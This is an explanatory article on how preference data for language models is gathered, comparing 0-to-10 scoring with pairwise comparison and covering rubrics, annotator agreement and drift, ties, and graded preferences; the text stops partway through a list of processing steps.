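# Scoring responses from 0 to 10 or comparing them in pairs: two ways to collect preference data for language models

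## What preference data is and the two ways of asking for it

Preference data records which responses to a prompt people found better. Developers use it late in the making of a language model, when the model can already write fluent text, to push it towards the answers people want. Annotators, who judge the responses, may be paid workers or ordinary users, but very often another language model, an "AI judge", does the work. The two basic ways to ask for a judgement are to have annotators score each response on a fixed scale, say 0 to 10, or to have them pick the better of two responses. The choice affects how much information the data contains and how well annotators agree with one another.

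### From prompts to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which does not by itself make it do what people ask. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example from early work with GPT. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model answered with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions paired with good answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, helps a lot, but many answers are still unsafe, made up or not very useful.

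Preference data is used because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it effectively impossible to capture human values directly in a single function. Both people and AI models find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and an annotator can judge an answer without knowing how to produce it.

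Developers first collect prompts, often from real users' requests. They then sample several responses to each from a model, which picks its words partly at random and so responds differently each time. Some teams add responses from other models. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, drew on a pool of 17 models. Annotators then judge the responses, and most teams store the outcome as a prompt with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. In a pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt asks what malaria is. The chosen response is a definition quoted from a US public health agency, and the rejected one is just an admission of not knowing. "Chosen" means only that a response is better than the other one in the pair. Lambert points out that both responses can be wrong and a model can still learn from the pair.

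Developers can train a language model on these pairs in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and scores the response's quality. The language model then generates new responses, and training adjusts it so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The second method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in a frozen copy of the model. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the many models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

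Both routes usually share one assumption about where judgements come from, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality value, r, and that annotators pick the response with the higher value most of the time, though not always. For two responses A and B to the same prompt:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. Suppose r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, and A should win about 73 comparisons out of 100. A difference of 3 would give A about 95 wins, and a difference of zero would give 50. Only the difference counts, so values of 102 and 101 would also give A about 73 wins. The hidden values therefore have no natural zero and are not marks out of ten. Nobody observes them directly, so training fits the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

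### Scores, comparisons and what each one tells

In absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring or rating, an annotator gives one response a number on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, an annotator says which of two responses to the same prompt is better. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgement on the same responses. For absolute scoring, annotators gave each response a whole number from 1 to 7, based on accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and their own subjective judgement. For pairwise comparison, they used the same criteria but answered "response 1", "response 2" or "equal".

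A small example will serve from here on. The prompt is "Why is the sea salty?", and a model has produced five responses, A to E. An annotator reads them one at a time and scores them out of 10:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

B and C are tied, and so are D and E. (A side-by-side judgement can separate them afterwards.)

The scores put the responses in order, with A at the top and D and E at the bottom, which is ordinal information. They also seem to give the distances between responses, with one point between A and B and two between B and D, which is cardinal information. A plain comparison, such as "A is better than B", gives only ordinal information.

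The distances between scores may not be meaningful. If the scale were fully cardinal, the step from 5 to 7 would be worth exactly twice the step from 7 to 8, for every annotator and every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue strongly for collecting cardinal data, but they do not accept ordinary rating scales as a source of it, since a response rated 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than one rated 5 out of 5. Bansal and colleagues likewise describe their 1–7 rating as an "ordinal value". Scores seem to give the order of the responses and perhaps a rough idea of the distances between them. They also indicate how good each response is on its own. An 8 suggests that response A is good, whereas if we know only that A beat B, both could still be poor.

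In practice the comparison dominates. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative orderings and often keep ratings as extra information alongside.

### What the annotator sees and what the annotator writes

The two formats, as people usually describe them, differ in two respects at once. An annotator who scores normally has one response on the screen and writes a number. An annotator who compares has two responses on the screen and writes a choice. But the number of responses on the screen does not settle the form of the answer, and a designer can set them separately:

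| | Writes a number for each response | Writes a choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees one response** | Isolated scoring: "A gets 8" | Accept or reject: thumbs up for A |
| **Sees two or more** | Scoring with both in view: "A gets 8, B gets 7" | Pairwise comparison: "A is better than B" |

The familiar thumbs-up button in chatbots lets the user accept or reject a single response without comparing it to another. These labels are easy to collect, and some training methods can use them without pairs.

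Annotators can see two responses side by side and still score each one separately, which is easy to mistake for pairwise comparison. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators each read 50 pairs of responses in random left-right order, but gave every response its own set of five ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers collected actual preferences in a separate study of 30 pairs, which they analysed on its own. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) has stricter instructions, which say that an evaluator's score for one response must not depend on their score for the other, and that the second response is there only to help them keep the 1–5 scale steady. It is doubtful how far people can follow these instructions, since someone who has just read a brilliant answer may well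 give the ordinary one next to it a lower score than they would have otherwise.

Annotators can also use a number to compare two responses. Lambert describes a five-point scale on which 1 means that A is much better, 3 is a tie and 5 means that B is much better. A 4 on this scale describes the pair rather than either response alone. In Whitfill and Slocum's own method, annotators state how much money they would pay to replace one response with the other, and this amount measures the gap between the two. Anyone using a dataset therefore needs to check whether its numbers describe single responses or pairs.

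Psychologists separated these two design choices well before anyone trained a chatbot. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, use the term joint evaluation for judging several options presented together and separate evaluation for judging each in isolation. People sometimes prefer one option in joint evaluation and the other in separate evaluation. Hsee (1996) set such reversals apart from an older kind, which appears when the form of the answer changes, for instance from choosing an option to putting a price on it. His explanation is that some qualities are hard to evaluate with nothing to compare them to. (Length might be one for chatbot responses. It is hard to say whether 300 words on sea salt is too many until a clear answer in 80 words turns up beside it.)

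*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports experiments that varied both how subjects answered and whether they evaluated the options separately or together. The subjects judged gambles with widely or narrowly spread payoffs, either by choosing one to play or by naming a minimum selling price. Whether they chose or priced, they preferred the widely spread gambles when they evaluated them separately and the narrowly spread ones when they evaluated them together. Gambles are very different from chatbot responses, so this is only evidence that seeing options separately or together can affect preferences by itself.

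He and colleagues had an AI judge score responses from 0 to 9, either one at a time or two at a time, and then trained a model with DPO on pairs built from the scores. Scoring one response at a time led to an average benchmark result of 43.45, against 41.47 for scoring two at a time. He and colleagues take this as evidence against pairwise comparison, but their judge wrote scores in both conditions. The experiment tested how seeing a second response affects the judge's scoring, and it doesn't show that asking "which is better?" would have done worse. In the comparison by Bansal and colleagues, annotators saw one response when they scored and two when they chose, so if the two sets of judgements disagree, either the different question or the different number of responses could be the cause.

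### Why scores convert into pairs but a comparison does not convert into scores

Five responses make ten pairs, since n responses make n(n − 1)/2. In the sea-salt example, the scores give a winner in eight of them. A scored higher than each of the other four, and B and C both scored higher than D and E. The other two pairs, B–C and D–E, are tied. A developer who has only scores can therefore still train on chosen and rejected responses, and many do.

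There is more than one way to do the conversion. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI judgements, and in datasets derived from it, the highest-scored response was paired with a random lower-scored one, so the example would yield a single pair with A as the chosen response. He et al. recommend pairs whose scores differ by 2 or 3 points, which would keep six of the eight pairs and drop A–B and A–C. *DARC* (2026) instead turns each annotator's ratings into results against one baseline response: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. With D as the baseline, A, B and C would all get 1 and E would get 0.5, so the one-point difference between A and B would be lost.

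Converting scores to plain wins and losses always loses some information of this kind. Scores of 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 would produce the same eight pairs as 8, 7, 7, 5 and 5, even though the annotator rated the first five responses much lower. Converted pairs also don't always match the choices annotators make when asked to compare responses directly. Bansal and colleagues found that the two differed in more than half of the comparisons they checked.

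Scoring is attractive because it is cheaper. Bansal and colleagues had five responses per prompt, so scoring them took five judgements, while comparing every pair took ten. They paid an AI judge $150 for about 24,600 scores and $600 for about 46,500 comparisons. The comparisons cost more partly because the judge made each one twice, with the order of the responses swapped.

Scores cannot be recovered from a single comparison. If we know only that an annotator preferred A to B, the scores could be 8 and 7, 8 and 2, or 3 and 2, and we have no way to tell which. With repeated comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula could estimate the difference between the hidden values. If A won 73 comparisons out of 100, for example, the difference would be about 1. But if A won the only comparison, its win rate is 100 per cent, which no finite difference produces. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets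 typically contain just one comparison for any given pair of responses.

Developers can train reward models on single comparisons and still get numbers out of them because the reward model pools thousands of comparisons across different prompts, and the Bradley–Terry assumption fills in the distances that no annotator supplied. Whitfill and Slocum object to that assumption. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100 per cent, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally large.

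## Scoring each response on its own scale with written guidelines

A score of 8 out of 10 is hard to interpret unless annotators agree on what earns an 8. One annotator may give it to any correct answer, while another gives it only to the best answers they see. Developers write guidelines in advance to define what earns each score.

### What goes into a guideline

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) includes an unusually full set of guidelines, which 29 professional annotators used to judge responses in Chinese. The guidelines divide quality into harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness, with concrete requirements under each. For instance, truthfulness includes staying faithful to the source text in a summary, and helpfulness includes leaving out redundant information. The dimensions also reflect the values of whoever picks them. Harmlessness here includes adherence to "core socialist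 values", which a developer outside China would be unlikely to ask for.

Annotators give each response one overall score from 0 to 5. Every score has an anchor, a description of the responses that deserve it (shortened here):

| Score | Label | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Severe errors | No practical value: harmful, blank, cut off, in the wrong language, or ignores the instructions |
| 1 | Extremely low quality | Very poor on all three dimensions, with major or numerous errors; generally unusable |
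| 2 | Below average | Obvious but not fatal problems; mostly unusable, with small parts usable after changes |
| 3 | Moderate | Basically meets the user's needs; minor errors with limited effect; partly usable after changes |
| 4 | Good | Meets the user's needs with no definite errors; mostly usable as it stands, but without highlights |
| 5 | Outstanding | Excellent on all three dimensions, with brilliant points; usable without any change |

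Annotators can check much of what the guidelines cover, such as whether a response contains errors, how serious they are, and how much of the text the user could keep. For example, an answer to "Why is the sea salty?" might explain that rain dissolves minerals out of rocks, rivers carry them to the sea, and evaporation leaves them there. This answer has no errors and no highlights, so it gets a 4. If it also gave the salt content of sea water as 10 per cent (the real figure is about 3.5 per cent), it would contain a minor error and get a 3. An answer that explained why the sea is blue instead would get a 0.

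Other parts of the table are vaguer. People differ on what counts as "brilliant", and no anchor covers a response that is excellent on two dimensions and bad on the third. Wen and colleagues therefore wrote further guidelines for different types of prompt, which balance the dimensions to suit the task and include detailed examples. For their AI judge, He and colleagues generated separate questions for each prompt to guide the scoring. The annotators in *CHEEMS* saw three responses to a prompt at a time, so they did not score each one in isolation, and they compared equally scored responses directly.

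A developer can also ask for a separate score on each attribute of a response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. Each level of each attribute has its own anchor, 25 in all. A 4 for verbosity means only that the response is long, so a high score isn't always good. Annotators also ticked boxes for faults such as contradictions or missing information, and recorded how sure they were about correctness.

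Worked examples leave less open to interpretation. In one example from these guidelines, the user asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3, although both get 4 for correctness. Annotators can learn from this that a user who asks for a yes or no should get just that, which the anchors alone don't make obvious.

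The guidelines also include rules for special cases. If a prompt requires internet access that the model may not have, a response that declines for this reason must score higher than one with made-up facts. In a long conversation, annotators judge only the last reply. They skip some prompts, including those that contain personal information or require coding skills.

Scores for different aspects of a response often measure nearly the same thing. In *HelpSteer2*, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together in exact proportion, so the second score adds little information. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so it measures something else. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open language model, an AI judge scored about 6.2 million responses on four aspects. The correlations between the aspects were all between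 0.84 and 0.92, so the average of the four was close to a single measure of quality.

Annotators also need practice, because people read the same anchor differently. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from language models, two raters independently scored the same 10 responses from 0 to 3, then discussed every gap of 2 or more points. This rule left out 1-point gaps, which are a third of the range. The raters also had to justify every 0 and 3 in writing, but not a 1 or 2. This discourages careless extreme scores, but it may also tempt tired raters to choose the middle ones.

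In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three annotators each scored five voice sessions alone, then met with a moderator to discuss their disagreements. They agreed on how to read the ambiguous parts but left the anchors unchanged and kept only informal notes. That works for three people who were all at the meeting, but a larger project has to write such agreements into its guidelines so that annotators who join later can follow them.

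Projects continue to review annotators' work after training them. Wen and colleagues gave each prompt to two annotators who could not see each other's answers, and required 90 per cent agreement. Annotators had to settle disagreements using the guidelines, not personal taste. Two teams then independently checked 30 per cent of the work each, and the organisers regularly hid samples with agreed answers among the reviewers' tasks. Wang, Dong and colleagues used three to five annotators per response and threw out about half of all annotations. Agreement rose considerably as they clarified the guidelines, added reviews and removed unreliable annotators, so it is hard to say how much the clearer guidelines contributed.

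### From six levels to eleven

A scale from 0 to 10 has eleven levels, so annotators can record smaller differences than on a six-level scale, and fewer responses tie. If scores were spread evenly, two random responses would tie one time in six on the six-level scale and one time in eleven on the 0 to 10 scale.

The five sea-salt responses, scored 8, 7, 7, 5 and 5, show the effect. Doubling the scores in the anchor table above puts "moderate" at 6 and "good" at 8, so response A is good, and B and C fall between moderate and good. On the six-level scale, the annotator would have to round B and C each to 3 or 4, and D and E each to 2 or 3. Depending on the rounding, two to six of the ten pairs would be ties, compared with two on the longer scale.

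The extra levels need their own anchors, because an annotator needs a reason to choose one side of each boundary between neighbouring scores. Six levels have five such boundaries and eleven have ten. Doubling the scores in a six-level table leaves 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 with no description. A developer could define a 7 as a response whose errors the user could fix by deleting a sentence, and a 6 as one where the user would have to look something up. Without such a rule, annotators choose between 6, 7 and 8 by impression.

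It may not be possible to write ten distinctions between scores that people can apply reliably. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 after a 30-minute training session, using a rubric and a reference answer worth a 5. Two annotators still gave the same score only about half the time. Much of the extra detail in an eleven-level score could therefore be noise. Averaging several annotators' scores is another way to get finer scores. Three annotators using a scale from 0 to 5 can produce 16 different averages.

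In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students and a set of AI judges scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. People and AI judges agreed best on the 0–5 scale. The raters could use fractions on every scale, so a score of 3.5 out of 5 was as fine a judgement as 7 out of 10. The result is therefore about the range of the numbers and does not show that six levels work best. It also measures how well AI judges match people, not how well people match one another.

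### Fewer judgements, but not always less reading

The most common argument for absolute scoring is that it takes fewer judgements. Whether it does, and by how much, depends on the number of responses to each prompt:

| Responses per prompt | Scores | Comparisons of every pair | Responses read for those comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 21 | 42 |

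The last column assumes that every pair arrives as a separate task, so that annotators read each response again for each comparison.

Wang, Dong and colleagues built their dataset with two responses per prompt. With only two, scoring saves no work over comparing, because the annotator reads both responses in either format and has to write two numbers instead of making one choice.

Scoring does save work when there are more responses, but less than the table suggests. A consistent annotator can sort five responses with at most seven well-chosen comparisons, because someone who prefers A to B and B to D need not compare A with D. Annotators can also look at more than two responses at once. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), annotators saw seven answers to a question together, scored each from 1 to 5 and then ranked them. A full ranking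 orders all 21 pairs without 21 separate tasks. Wen and colleagues split each set of five responses into five overlapping groups of three, which covers all ten pairs with 15 readings instead of 20.

Reading and checking responses can take up most of an annotator's time. Annotators in *CHEEMS* completed about 40 groups of three in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could use any tools they needed to check facts. Typing a number or clicking a choice takes only seconds, so absolute scoring saves money mainly when it spares people from rereading the same response.

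### Comparing scores across prompts

A score on a fixed scale should mean the same thing for every prompt. Developers could then find the topics where a model does worst, or keep only the responses in a dataset that score 8 or more.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF* that a Bradley–Terry reward model, which is trained on comparisons, does not produce scores that are calibrated across prompts. A score of −14.5, for example, only means something relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores for one prompt could all be 100 points higher than those for another, and no comparison within a prompt would reveal it.

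Human scores avoid this problem only if annotators apply one standard throughout. The anchors have to describe the response itself, as "usable without any change" does, and not its rank among the responses on the screen. The developer also has to correct for annotator offsets, the amounts by which individual annotators tend to score above or below average. Suppose an annotator who usually scores a point above average gives an answer about sea salt an 8, and one who usually scores a point below average gives an answer about tides a 7. The corrected scores are 7 and 8, so the answer about tides now ranks higher. To estimate the offsets, a developer needs annotators to score some of the same responses. Wang, Dong and colleagues had about 1,000 annotators, and any particular few of them rarely scored the same samples, so this correction would have been difficult.

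A 4 for a limerick may not be worth as much as a 4 for tax advice. Guidelines for each type of prompt make scores fairer within that type, but they can also shift the standard between types. The same problem arises with AI judges. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) calibrates their judgements across prompts using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how able each candidate is.

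Wang, Zeng and colleagues use yes-or-no judgements on named principles, such as whether a response is concise, instead of rating scales. They cite earlier findings that five-point scores are hard to calibrate between people, who have different expectations for a 3 or a 4. Their argument is a reason to doubt the scores of reward models trained on comparisons, but it isn't evidence that human scores from 0 to 10 work better.

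### Bad pairs, gaps and faults

A plain comparison produces a winner even when both responses are bad. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 to clean HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of comparisons. In one harmlessness test set, they removed 903 of 2,307 pairs because even the chosen response was judged toxic. With scores, a developer can set a minimum and drop every pair whose chosen response falls below it.

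Comparisons can do something similar if the annotator is allowed to decline to choose. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to make no choice when both responses were toxic or harmful. A floor is more flexible, because developers can move it after annotation ends, but annotator offsets affect it. A floor of 6 would remove some decent responses scored by a strict annotator and keep some poor ones scored by a lenient annotator. Dropping bad pairs also may not always help, since, as Lambert points out, a model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong.

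Scores also show the size of the gap between two responses, so developers can leave out near-ties or give clear wins more weight. If an annotator adds a point to every score, A gets a 9 and D a 6 instead of an 8 and a 5, but the gap is still 3. An annotator who uses only the middle of the scale shrinks the gap, and might record it as 1. The steps on the scale are also unlikely to be equal. In the *CHEEMS* table, a response gets from 3 to 4 by losing its minor errors, but it needs something brilliant to get from 4 to 5.

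Small gaps between two responses' scores are the least reliable. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, two annotators differed by one point on about 31 per cent of responses, so a one-point gap may easily be due to chance, while a three-point gap probably isn't. Wang, Dong and colleagues tried to make gaps more reliable by having annotators score both responses to a prompt one after the other and asking them to give a much higher score to a much better response. This probably helps, but it means annotators compare the responses as they score them.

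Comparisons can record the size of a gap as well. For *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, annotators used a five-point comparison scale like the one Lambert describes. The developers used the results to rank models, and the ranking did not change when they ignored the difference between slight and clear wins. The finer answers did, however, help annotators feel confident in their choices. (Training a model on the same data might make more use of the difference.)

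Scoring can also show what is wrong with a single response. In one example from *HelpSteer2*, a user asks for ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the response blames a tainted body and soul and recommends spiritual guidance. It gets 0 for correctness, 1 for helpfulness and 3 for coherence, and it fails on safety. A developer can tell from these scores that the writing is fairly clear and the content is the problem, which a lost comparison would not show.

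But this detail comes from scoring separate attributes, and a single score of 1 out of 10 would be almost as uninformative as a lost comparison. Developers can also collect such detail in a comparison task. The annotators for *Command A* scored each response from 1 to 5 and could label common failures before choosing between the two. The annotators for *CHEEMS* highlighted the faulty passages in each response.

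### How scales go wrong in use

A scale is much less useful when most responses get the same score. The average coherence score in *HelpSteer2* was 3.64 out of 4, up from 3.30 in the previous version of the dataset, which used weaker models. Wang, Dong and colleagues conclude that writing coherently is no longer difficult for stronger models. The scores may well be right, but they hardly separate one response from another. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness also fell, from 0.63 to 0.50. Helpfulness scores averaged 2.87 and remained widely spread, so the bunching depended on the attribute.

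The obvious remedy is to make the top score harder to reach, as Wen and colleagues did by reserving the 5 for responses with highlights. But if a developer raises the standard each time models improve, a 4 from this year no longer means the same thing as a 4 from last year, and the scores lose the comparability that was one of the reasons for using them.

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, wanted to train a model to ask good questions about research papers. In a pilot, annotators scored such questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding in the paper. A quarter of the way through, more than 85 per cent of the ratings were 1s or 5s, so the researchers switched to scoring each quality as 0 or 1.

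These qualities may really be yes-or-no matters, since a question either points to something specific in the paper or doesn't. The annotators may also have had no clear idea of what a 2, 3 or 4 meant, and the pilot can't show which explanation is right. The pattern may not carry over to chatbot answers, because the annotators were the researchers themselves and they were judging questions. Their new method is still a form of absolute scoring, in which three yes-or-no answers add up to a score from 0 to 3 and each point has a definite reason.

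Standards can also drift over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average, which rose to 1.7 to 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was steady for two of the three annotators. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same late batches. Tired annotators who repeat their last answer would produce this pattern, although a stretch of similar texts could also lengthen the runs.

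Drift doesn't always come from a long session. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, two annotators labelled sentences, and "annoying" was one of the labels. The researchers secretly showed each of them 80 sentences twice. One gave the same label again 61 times and the other 67 times. The second annotator's share of "annoying" labels for recent papers also rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent between two batches labelled on different days, but it stayed flat within each batch. Shorter sessions would not have prevented that. (The second batch came after the researchers had analysed the first, which may have influenced the labels.)

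Researchers have tried several remedies for drift. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, each annotator worked through the sessions in a different random order, so fatigue didn't always affect the same sessions. Hidden repeats measure drift but don't prevent it. Liu and colleagues had annotators review all their scores at the end and sign a statement that the scores were consistent. None of these projects tested how much the scores would have drifted without the remedy, so the benefits are plausible but unmeasured.

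A random order can even make the gaps between responses less reliable. Suppose a developer scatters the five sea-salt responses over a week, and the annotator is a point stricter by Thursday. Response B, scored on Monday, gets its 7, but C, scored on Thursday, gets a 6, so a tie becomes a win for B. If the annotator had scored all five in one sitting, the change would have affected them equally and left the gaps the same. But the annotator would then remember each response while reading the next, so the scores would no longer be fully isolated.

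## Comparing two responses directly

When annotators only have to pick the better of two responses, a change in how strict they are affects both responses and largely cancels out. But developers still have to decide which answers annotators can give, and what annotators should do when they can't tell two responses apart.

### Forced choice, ties and degrees of preference

There are three common variants:

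| Variant | Allowed answers | Gain | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | Every pair gets a winner, and annotators have to look for small differences | Whether the annotator had a real preference |
| Choice with "equal" | A, B or equal | Annotators don't have to invent a preference | Why they answered "equal" |
| Graded preference | A or B, with a degree such as "slightly" or "much" better | A rough size for the gap | What each annotator means by "slightly" |

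Some graded scales also include "equal".

In the sea-salt example, responses B and C both scored 7. Under forced choice, an annotator who sees no difference between them still has to pick one, and the record looks the same as if they strongly preferred it. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left out the "equal" option so that annotators would not avoid choosing and would look more carefully. Some annotators picked a winner and then wrote in their justification that the responses were equal.

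Guidelines can include a rule for breaking ties. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues told annotators to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. This makes the answers more consistent, but a win may then mean only that one response was shorter, and the stored preference doesn't show which wins were decided by length.

When people can answer "equal", some groups do so far more often than others. Three annotators who compared 150 pairs for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) called between 8 and 11 per cent of them ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets in which 30 to 40 per cent of votes were draws. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models.

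A draw can be poor evidence that two models are equally good. *Command A* counted a tie as half a win, and common rating systems move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in updating the ratings, their predictions of later votes, including draws, became 1 to 3 per cent more accurate in relative terms. Leaving out the same number of random votes made no difference. Draws were about 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly affected how likely a draw was. For example, nearly every model gives the same correct answer when asked for the chemical formula of table salt, so a tie is an accurate judgement of the two responses but weak evidence of how the models compare.

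"Equal" may also mean that the annotator can't decide. When Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, the lowest of its four grades was "negligibly better / unsure", so the data doesn't show whether an annotator who chose it saw a small difference or was unsure.

Graded preferences help identify the comparisons that people are most likely to judge the same way again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74 per cent) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59 per cent) where they had said "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few judgements it could easily be due to chance.

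Grades such as "slightly better" have no fixed meaning. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest that guidelines define "slightly better" as a pair where 75 per cent of people would prefer the better response. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 between the two responses' hidden values. But the definition measures how many people would agree rather than how much better the response is, so an annotator who followed it would have to give a very strong grade to a response that only corrected an obvious spelling error.

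Wang, Bukharin and colleagues defined each grade of preference by how the two responses differ. Annotators should choose "slightly better" only if the responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well, and "much better" if one is correct and the other isn't. These definitions work like the anchors on a rating scale, and annotators can check whether a pair of responses meets them.

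Even with written definitions, groups of annotators may use grades differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 graded comparisons collected through two vendors. The averaged preferences clustered around "better" for one side or the other in the parts that one vendor annotated, but around no preference in the multilingual part, which the other vendor annotated. The first vendor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the responses.

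Developers who want to train on grades have to turn them into numbers, and the choice of numbers is fairly arbitrary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that gives four grades the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and another that gives them probabilities of 95, 85, 75 and 65 per cent. The annotators' answers don't justify either set, so Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the boundaries between grades from the data. Other developers use grades mainly as a filter. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta collected four grades for Llama 3 but kept only the comparisons with the top two grades, which it treated as the same.

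### The reasons developers give for comparing

Meta used more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, and chose the format mainly to get as many different prompts as possible. Annotators wrote each prompt themselves and then compared two responses from different versions of the model. The less time they spent judging responses, the more prompts they could write. This is a reason to have few responses per prompt, but not to choose comparing over scoring, since scoring two responses takes about as much reading as comparing them. Meta left other formats for future work.

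Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) collected about 222,000 comparisons for ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, they say they used pairs to ensure that annotators were consistent with one another. Pairs could plausibly help, since a strict annotator and a lenient one can still agree on which response is better, but they did not measure whether comparing was more consistent than scoring. They also credit detailed criteria with making the preferences more reliable, and they later removed ties and contradictory preferences, so the final data was bound to be more consistent than the annotators were.

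A more recent project allowed neither scores nor ties. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided. Lv and colleagues chose comparisons because they are easier to collect than a separate expert-written marking scheme for every question. Simple scores out of 10 would also be easier to collect than such schemes, so this is little reason to prefer comparisons to scores. Lv and colleagues add that relative judgements capture fine differences that generic criteria miss.

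They banned ties because in pilot studies ties were concentrated on borderline pairs, and these became the noisiest part of the data. Such pairs are just as hard to judge when annotators must choose, so doubt leads to disagreement between them. Suppose two reports are equally good and three experts each pick one at random. They will split two to one three times out of four and agree unanimously the rest of the time. One report always wins, because three votes between two options can't tie. A split vote would show some of the doubt, but the training data records only which report was preferred and which was rejected.

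The pipeline also uses absolute judgements. Before the experts see anything, human reviewers and an AI model remove reports with obvious factual errors or disorganised citations, and only the two best reports go forward. The experts therefore choose between two fairly good reports, which is harder than spotting a bad one. Lv and colleagues encourage them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair.

*TaP* (2025) had AI judges compare responses in pairs, despite the higher cost, because the researchers expected this to give more precise preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues make a similar point about human ratings, since two responses may both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even when one is better. They could check this because their annotators both scored and compared the same responses.

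### Scores and comparisons from the same annotators

HelpSteer2-Preference adds comparisons to the scores in HelpSteer2. After scoring both responses to a prompt, annotators said which one was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. The dataset stores these preferences as −1, −2 or −3 for Response 1 and 1, 2 or 3 for Response 2. There is no 0 because annotators couldn't answer "equal", but they could answer "Neither response is valid" if both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

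The guidelines rank instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. In one example, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, and the one with more facts and better formatting is "slightly better". In another, the prompt asks for a list labelled with lower-case letters. One response does this, while the other uses capitals and gets the facts about respiration wrong, so the first is "much better".

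Three to five annotators judged each pair independently, although fewer than 10 per cent of pairs ended up with under three usable judgements. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then processed the answers in four steps:

1. They kept the three preferences closest to one another, to remove outliers.
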